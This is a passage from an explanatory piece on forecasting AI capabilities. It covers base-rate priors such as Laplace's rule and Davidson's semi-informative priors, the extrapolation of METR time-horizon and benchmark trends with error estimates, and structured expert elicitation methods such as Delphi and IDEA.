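The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the opposite problem, in which an event has happened every time so far. Someone who has seen the sun rise on three days out of three has a 100% success rate but can't be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first observation, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count. By the same rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success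 on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed trial. The rule is far too optimistic about the early years, implying that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If each month counts as a trial instead, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

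Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses, written here as 1/m. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + m). The chance that the next k trials all fail is therefore

(n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves a simple formula:

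Chance of success within k trials = 1 − (n + m − 1)/(n + m + k − 1)

Counting each year from 1956 to 2025 as one failed trial gives 70 failures. Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of success in the first year at 1/2 (m = 2), then gives a 1 − 71/81, or 12.3%, chance of success within the next ten years. Setting the first-year chance at 1/300 (m = 300) lowers the ten-year chance to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%.

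These two forecasters have learned very different amounts from the same 70 years. The one with m = 2 began with a 91% chance of success within a decade and is now at 12.3%. The one with m = 300 began at 3.2% and has barely moved, since someone who expects a project to take centuries isn't surprised when it takes more than 70 years. So, as Davidson points out, a very low forecast for AGI has to come mostly from a belief, held before the work began, that the problem was extremely hard, rather than from the decades of failed attempts.

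Laplace's rule is also the basis for the common argument that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month, which nobody would expect to come down in another month, because people know how long buildings usually last. The argument only works once something has lasted much longer than anyone expected.

### Choosing m, the start date and the trial

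Davidson chose m using four reference classes. The table applies his figures to the ten years after 70 failures.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 7.8% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| The same class, lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% |
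| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

Davidson's estimates vary most within the class he thought most relevant, ambitious technologies, where they differ by a factor of more than 20. His list of 11 scientific and technological achievements has a median completion time of 75 years, but a list of achievements leaves out the projects that failed. Mathematical conjectures have the best data but, in his view, the least in common with AGI. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300, and said that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

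Additional years without AGI only slowly reveal which estimate is better. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, 64 years without AGI would have shifted the weights only to 39% and 61%.

The start date matters most when the assumed first-year chance of AGI is high. If that chance is 1 in 100, Davidson's probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 8.9% when the count of years without AGI starts in 1956. It is 12% when the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 0.22% when it starts in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. But that last calculation gives a year before the invention of writing the same weight as 2020. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139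 to 220 trials, and the probability rose to between 4% and 5%.

Davidson defined a trial as a calendar year, but also as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. His central estimates for 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The last two are higher because research effort and computing power were growing so fast that many trials would fall between 2020 and 2036.

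For example, his assumptions about computing power imply that the largest training run grew by about 17.7 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020. By 2036, he expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper and spending on the largest run to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. Together, these changes would add between 3.3 and 6.3 powers of ten. For a forecaster with little initial scepticism, the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly the share of the total growth from 1956 to 2036 that happens after 2020. That share is 3.3 out of 21, or 16%, with low spending, and 6.3 out of 24, or 26%, with high spending.

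Davidson combined all this with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100. These estimates were for someone in early 2021 who knew how much effort had gone into AI and that it hadn't produced AGI, but knew nothing about what AI systems could do. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. The estimate falls over the same five years in which language models went from a research topic to everyday office software, because the method only tracks whether AGI has arrived.

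A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2022 guide to the framework from Epoch AI, argued that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior "useless". Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials don't need to be real, because they are just a way to produce a spread of probabilities over how much effort AGI will take. He argues that other ways of producing one give similar results given similar assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but m is still a judgement based on very little data. Davidson proposed testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter in the 20th century, but left that for future work.

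### How often technology trends jump

Most practical questions are about whether an existing measure, such as a test score, will keep rising at the same speed. The relevant base rate is how often such trends have suddenly jumped or stalled.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for sudden jumps in 38 technology trends by AI Impacts, a research group. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Ten events clearly equaled more than a century of progress. For example, explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

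About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and the average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year. If that rate applied to AI and jumps were independent, someone following ten AI measures for ten years would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. Large jumps are uncommon, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend.

It is hard to tell whether 0.1% is too high or too low for AI. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, which biases the figure upward, and AI Impacts (2015) warns that the project does not estimate how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends. But some of the trends go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800, so a rate for modern technology alone could be higher. Jumps of any size were also more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 per trend, than in other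 measures, which averaged 0.7. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress were more common, occurring at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to be faster afterwards than before.

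Some jumps were predictable. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. AI could arrive at work in a similar way. If a firm can only use a system that handles a whole case file, years of improvement on shorter documents will make no difference to it, and then the change will look sudden. Forecasters can address this by tracking whatever limits the system's use, as well as the result.

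The study describes a few stalls but didn't count them, so it offers no base rate for them. After the largest Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. A forecaster who wants to know how likely AI progress is to stall will have to count stalls separately.

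### Base rates in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. They last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT's release. Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected the reasons the teams gave for their forecasts. The teams wrote them jointly, so we can't tell which reasons came from superforecasters.

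On one question, superforecasters and experts forecast when a single system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert 2046. One team explained that its members differed mainly in whether they projected from the models of the past year or two or took "the long view", which considered that the idea of AI had been around for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions in that time had failed. The same team also cited Davidson's results, which gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2060, alongside expert opinion and a model based on computing power, which both gave about a 50% chance by 2060 or earlier.

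Other arguments used different reference classes. One team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as evidence that technology forecasts, and AI forecasts in particular, tend to predict advances too early. Another noted that earlier approaches to machine learning had produced rapid gains and then reached their limits. The same team also recorded the opposite argument, that researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected.

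These base-rate arguments lead to opposite conclusions. A forecaster who expects slow progress can choose the class of failed AI predictions, while one who expects fast progress can choose the class of recent milestones. In the passages Hadshar quotes, the teams hardly ever counted how many predictions had failed or milestones had come early, so readers can't tell which class has the stronger record. It is safer to write down the classes before working out any answers, include at least one likely to give an unwelcome result, and publish them all.

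### What a fast period proves

AI systems then improved faster than most participants had expected. A defender of long-run base rates can reply that one period of fast progress does not refute a method meant to predict averages over long periods. AI research has gone through booms and slumps over seventy years, and a forecaster who uses the average will underestimate progress in every boom and overestimate it in every slump. The many AI results since 2022 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same few companies, technique and surge of investment.

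This defence is right that a fast period isn't a refutation, but it should still change how much a forecaster relies on the method. Suppose she is 80% sure that her long-run reference class suits AI. If it does, she thinks that a period as fast as the one since 2022 had a 10% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, a 60% chance. After seeing the fast period, her confidence in the class should be

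(0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

She has gone from 80% to 40% based on effectively one observation. The reference class may still help her forecast 2060, since booms and slumps will have had time to average out by then, but it is a poor guide to 2028 if she can already see that the boom is continuing.

The defence also assumes that the future will be similar enough to past cases for their average to apply. A calendar-year count gives 2026 the same chance of success as 1966, when researchers had a tiny fraction of today's computing power. Even the version that counts computing power can go out of date quickly. Davidson's low-spending assumption allowed the largest training run to grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. At the 4.2-fold annual growth that CeSIA gives, the largest run would have grown about 5,500-fold in the first six years. A forecaster can correct for this by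 counting more trials, but the accuracy of her base rate then depends on how well she predicts the amount of computing power companies will buy.

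## Extending a measured trend

A base rate doesn't reflect how close systems have come to a goal. If someone has measured their progress, a forecaster can use those measurements instead. She picks a series, a scale and a window of past data, fits a line, extends it to the date in question, adds an interval for error, and checks the method on data she left out of the fit. The arithmetic is easy, but the choice of series, scale and window can change the answer a great deal.

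### Picking a series and a scale

The series should measure something close to what the question asks about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, contains a short series relevant to forecasting how much research AI agents will be able to do unaided. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

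The simplest forecast adds another 23 points every seven months, which takes the success rate past 100% by July 2028. Forecasters avoid this by fitting the line to the log-odds of a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction and p/(1 − p) is the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds for OpenAI's agents rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a 2.85-fold increase, and extending a straight line in log-odds multiplies them by 2.85 every seven months.

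| Date | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 (OpenAI's estimate) | 46% | 46% |
| May 2027 | 69% | 71% |
| December 2027 | 92% | 87% |
| July 2028 | 115% | 95% |

The two lines barely differ in the middle of the range, so the choice matters mostly near 0% and 100%. It can also change which tasks show more progress. On tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35%. That is slightly less progress than on the shorter tasks in percentage points (22 against 23), but more in odds, which grew 3.6-fold. With two readings per series, we can't tell how much the readings scatter, so the table is not a serious forecast for 2028.

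There is a reason to expect log-odds to follow a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. The log-odds of this score are α(C − D). If ability grows steadily, so do the log-odds, while the score itself follows an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom of that curve, even large gains in ability hardly change the score, so a benchmark that every model still fails is a poor basis for a forecast.

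Time horizons have no upper limit, and forecasters put them on a log scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate follows

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

where h₀ is the starting horizon, t the time since then and T the doubling time. Taking base-2 logarithms gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/T, a straight line that rises by one with each doubling. METR already uses a log scale when it calculates the horizon of a single model, because the curve it fits relates the success rate to the logarithm of the time a person needs, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

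Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal distances on this scale are equally hard to cover. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

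*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold increase was in the range Fithian considers easy, yet it took 21 months. Over the next 14 months, the horizon grew 18-fold, to 12 hours. If Fithian is right that each doubling is harder in this later range, AI progress has sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

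### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and METR later put its 50% horizon at 214 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 182 days later. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, it would grow by 0.88 of a doubling in that time, to 214 × 2^0.88, or about 394 minutes (6.6 hours). The table repeats the calculation for two other doubling times and extends each trend for two years from a 12-hour horizon.

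| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Projection for February 5, 2026 | Two years after a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | since 2019 | 6.6 hours | 138 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 9.3 hours | 571 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 14.7 hours | 3,534 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling about every 104 days. Progress seems to have been faster than the long-run trend but slower than the most recent one.

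However, only one of these three doubling times, the 207-day figure, was available in August 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) had reported a doubling about every seven months. METR published the other two in January 2026, when it also revised its set of tasks. A careful reader could still have suspected a faster rate, because *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given a projection of about 10 hours.

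The measurements also changed. The 214-minute figure comes from METR's January 2026 table, so a forecaster in August could not have started from it. The 12-hour figure reflects a March 2026 correction that cut the values of recent models by up to 20%. If that correction had lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, the three projections would be 5.2, 7.5 and 11.8 hours, and the 89-day trend, which looked too fast, would almost exactly match the 12-hour figure.

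METR can't measure such long horizons precisely, which is a larger problem. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy. All three projections fall inside that interval, so the result doesn't establish which doubling time was best. For a manager planning six months ahead, the choice of doubling time changed the projected task length by a factor of 2.2. Over two years the factor is about 26, with projections ranging from 3.5 to 88 working weeks.

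### How far a trend forecast can miss

Forecasters have extended trends in other technologies for decades, so we can check how often they were wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for the likely error of such a forecast and tests it on past costs.

They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and that later years don't undo the shock. The forecast starts from the latest reading and extends the average change over the past m years for another τ years. It can miss for two reasons. Each future year brings a new shock with variance σ², which adds up to σ²τ. The average change is also only an estimate, with variance σ²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which adds σ²τ²/m. Together:

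error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of yearly changes, so m = 6 requires seven yearly readings. The standard error is then √(2 + 4/6) × σ, or 1.63σ, for a forecast two years ahead, and √(5 + 25/6) × σ, or 3.03σ, for a forecast five years ahead.

The formula treats σ as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few readings. Farmer and Lafond show that this raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 for six changes.

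To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. They started from each past year with enough data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Better-than-average years tended to follow one another, so the shocks were not independent. The data clearly rejected the simple version of the formula, but a version with correlated shocks fitted well.

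| Standard error with six yearly changes | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, σ known | 1.63σ | 3.03σ |
| σ estimated from the same data | 2.11σ | 3.91σ |
| Squared error doubled as well, as in the test | about 3.0σ | about 5.5σ |

The last row is a rough adjustment because the doubling comes from forecasts based on five changes. It is still a better guide than the first, and its errors are almost twice as large.

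The value of σ matters just as much. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The typical shock was about half the average yearly improvement for transistors and about equal to it for DNA sequencing. Suppose an AI measure has doubled twice a year on average over six years, with typical shocks of one doubling, which makes it about as steady as transistors. Two years ahead, the central forecast is a 16-fold increase, and one standard error either way, using the last row of the table, gives a range from 2-fold to about 130-fold. Five years ahead, the central forecast is about 1,000-fold, with a range from about 20-fold to more than 40,000-fold.

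Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They could identify these because they had the full record. A forecaster who picks a benchmark because its scores have been climbing doesn't know whether it will turn out like those 13.

A short record limits trend extrapolation much as short experience limits a practitioner's judgement, and many AI series are much shorter than six years. When METR published its 89-day doubling time, the fit covered about two years of models, no longer than many practitioners had used AI at work. The correction for an estimated σ needs more than three changes, so it doesn't work with two yearly ones. Monthly readings give a better estimate of σ but don't make the record any longer. When a forecast reaches as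 far ahead as the record goes back, τ equals m and the two parts of the formula are equal. Uncertainty about the slope then adds as much to the forecast error as all the future shocks, whether the forecaster counts 2 years or 24 months.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer windows, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test widely. In the AI example, however, the long window starting in 2019 gave the lowest projection and missed by almost half. That is one noisy case, and it shouldn't outweigh results from 53 technologies. But a longer window only helps if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed, and there is some evidence that it has in AI.

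### How trend forecasts have done on AI

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to support a trend, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them. From 1,324 scores of 179 models, they estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Because some models took several of the tests, two models can be compared even if they never took the same one. The ability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was about one year's progress. Epoch uses the same approach for its capability index.

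Ho and colleagues then checked what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the straight line from the start of September 2024. The forecast would have been slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After October 2024, every model that raised the top score was a reasoning model. It is encouraging that the error was small despite this change, but this was only one test over one year.

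Individual benchmarks and tasks are harder to predict. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extended the trend in scores to models trained with ten times as much computing power. The errors averaged 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, but 18 points on single tasks. Practitioners usually ask about single tasks, such as reconciling accounts, so the errors in their forecasts should be closer to 18 points.

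*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested several forecasting methods on 38 earlier models and used its preferred method to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best score that February was 80.9%. Six points is a modest error for a forecast made a year ahead, and the benchmark's faulty tasks may account for part of it.

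Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to their index and found that the best fit had a break in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as steep, just short of the ratio above 2 that they had decided to count as an acceleration. Their method also produced false positives, detecting an acceleration on average 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The stronger evidence is that METR's time horizons also suggest a change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. The two series are not fully independent, because they cover mostly the same models from the same few companies.

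METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

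These second-hand figures allow a rough check of the January doubling times against data METR didn't have when it fitted them. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 210 days after Claude Opus 4.6. From a starting point of 12 hours, doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days give 24, 36 and 62 hours. "About a work week" is roughly 40 hours, so the middle figure is closest and the long-run trend again looks too slow. But the starting point could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, METR has changed its tasks since then, and "about a work week" is imprecise.

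Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts a line on a log scale without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

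### When the test runs out or changes

A trend in test scores ends when models reach the highest possible score, and faulty tasks can put that ceiling well below 100%. A forecaster can replace the usual log-odds with ln(p/(c − p)), where p is the score and c is the ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, the last rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, adds 0.35 to the log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.15 if the ceiling is 84%, roughly the share of sound tasks. Tests can also have a floor, since random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options.

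Time horizons have a ceiling too, because METR can tell how far a model's ability extends only if the model fails some tasks. In May 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the tasks left plenty of room at 80%. A forecaster can therefore use the same tasks for longer by switching to the 80% horizon. Marcus also notes that the model was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. When one series bends upward and a broader one doesn't, it is sensible to suspect a problem with the first series before concluding that AI has sped up.

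Replacing the test solves the ceiling problem but makes old and new results harder to compare. METR's January revision covered only 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but a forecaster who joins old estimates for early models to new estimates for later ones can still mistake a change in the test for a change in AI. The safest way to join the two series is to compare the models tested on both versions and shift one series by the average difference on a log scale.

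### Choosing the window after the fact

With three doubling times and two or three possible starting models, a forecaster can find a combination that would have predicted almost any recent result, so a match is not evidence about the future. To guard against this, she can write down which time window she will use to fit the trend before she sees the next measurement, or give each window a fixed weight. If she weights the 207-, 131- and 89-day doubling times equally, her forecast for two years out will rightly span a large factor.

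An argument about Anthropic in November 2026 depended on these choices. METR spent several weeks inside the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on the assessment, Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

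The result also depends on which models are in the series. Anthropic had earlier reported a ratio of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi takes the acceleration very seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in speed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company that moves from second place to first can improve faster than the best available model does, so its trend is a poor guide to the whole field.

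Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Either way, someone forecasting what AI will do for her own profession should prefer a series of models she can buy.

### When the series is not the job

METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, have results that somebody can check, but many jobs consist largely of work whose results are hard to check. METR's November update included some work of this kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters can't use a trend fitted to programming tasks to predict when these failures will end.

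Naam argues that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is large even within AI research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people with general programming skill, and someone who knows the particular code can be up to ten times as fast.

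If real work improved at the same rate as the benchmark, such a gap would only cause a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If so, the delay keeps getting longer. His figure for OpenAI covers only a few months, though, and includes his own adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, which is not slow. Because the dispute is about how soon AI will be reliable on real work, a forecaster needs an 80% series from real work, even a short one, more than a long benchmark series.

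### Inputs that may stop growing

Extending a trend over time implicitly assumes that whatever drives it, such as computing power, will keep growing. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power one of the better-founded inputs to a forecast, because these trends follow from hardware economics and large investments that companies have already made.

Ho and colleagues provide a way to estimate what would happen if computing power stopped growing. They find that better training methods alone would raise their index by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. Their conversion from the index to time horizons is

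horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's score on the index. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. At 0.3 units, it doubles about every seven and a half. Over two years, that is the difference between a 58-fold and a 9-fold increase. The 0.3 is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and it may be too high for this purpose, because researchers also need computing power to discover better methods.

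For other technologies, extending a trend in the inputs instead of a trend over calendar time has made little difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's study, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product factories had made. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that either is right than it might seem.

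Researchers disagree about what is driving AI progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration and attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it calls that share very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, in which case a straight-line forecast would be too low. If Imas and Garicano are right, the pace depends on budgets that will have to level off. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, which doesn't cover the two- and five-year forecasts that most professionals want.

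## Running a panel of experts

When the available data can't settle what is driving AI progress, a forecaster can ask several informed people and combine their answers. If the forecaster just emails ten colleagues, the result will depend on who replies, how they read the question and whose opinion they heard last. Structured elicitation limits these influences with a fixed procedure. The organizer recruits people from several groups, gives everyone the same background data, collects private estimates, has the panel exchange reasons, and collects private estimates again. The organizer then combines the second-round estimates into one forecast, using a rule chosen in advance, and publishes it along with their spread.

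### Whom to ask

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff may know more about coming models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and staff gain if the company succeeds. We can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributes to the gap.

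AI researchers differ among themselves too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the other two.

A broader panel may suffer less from this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The four expert groups had similar views. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would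 produce about 20.

For a question about a particular job, it makes sense to recruit people by what they know. In the earlier example, where the question is whether a coding agent will fix at least 30 of a team's 40 bug reports, the organizer might recruit two engineers from the team, the usual reviewer, an AI researcher and a superforecaster. Someone whose budget depends on the agent's success can still contribute reasons without having their estimate counted.

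The organizer should also record who declined. AI Impacts' latest survey, conducted in late 2024, invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey took its names.

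### From the first estimate to the second

The background data should include past values, base rates, any trend, and the rules for resolution. Errors in this data matter because people tend to start from the number they are shown. LEAP told its experts that generative AI currently assisted 2% of US working hours, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. The 2% figure came from an early version of a study whose later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The median forecast is nine times the value the experts saw, but only about four times the middle of the later range. We don't know what they would have forecast if they had seen that range instead.

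Panelists then write down their first estimates privately, so that a senior or talkative member can't sway the others. Three established methods differ in what happens before and after this step.

RAND researchers developed Delphi in the 1950s. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* explains that the organizer circulates a summary of the first estimates and asks for new ones, sometimes over several rounds. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one round of private research and estimates, a discussion, and a second private round. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which tests the experts instead of having them revise their estimates.

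| Step | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private, with a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate | Private, for the real questions and for test questions |
| Exchange of reasons | Usually through the organizer's summary | Panelists see all estimates and reasons, then discuss them | Not part of the scoring procedure |
| Second estimates | One or more further rounds | One private round | None required |
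| Combination | Usually a median or mean | By a mathematical rule that the organizer chooses | By weights based on the test questions |

All three leave recruitment largely to the organizer. IDEA suits most AI questions because panelists know different things. The reviewer may know that a quarter of the bug reports omit the steps needed to reproduce the fault, and the AI researcher may know that a better agent is due in February. The discussion brings out these facts and any differences in how panelists understand the question. IDEA panelists also "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons the outcome they expect might not happen.

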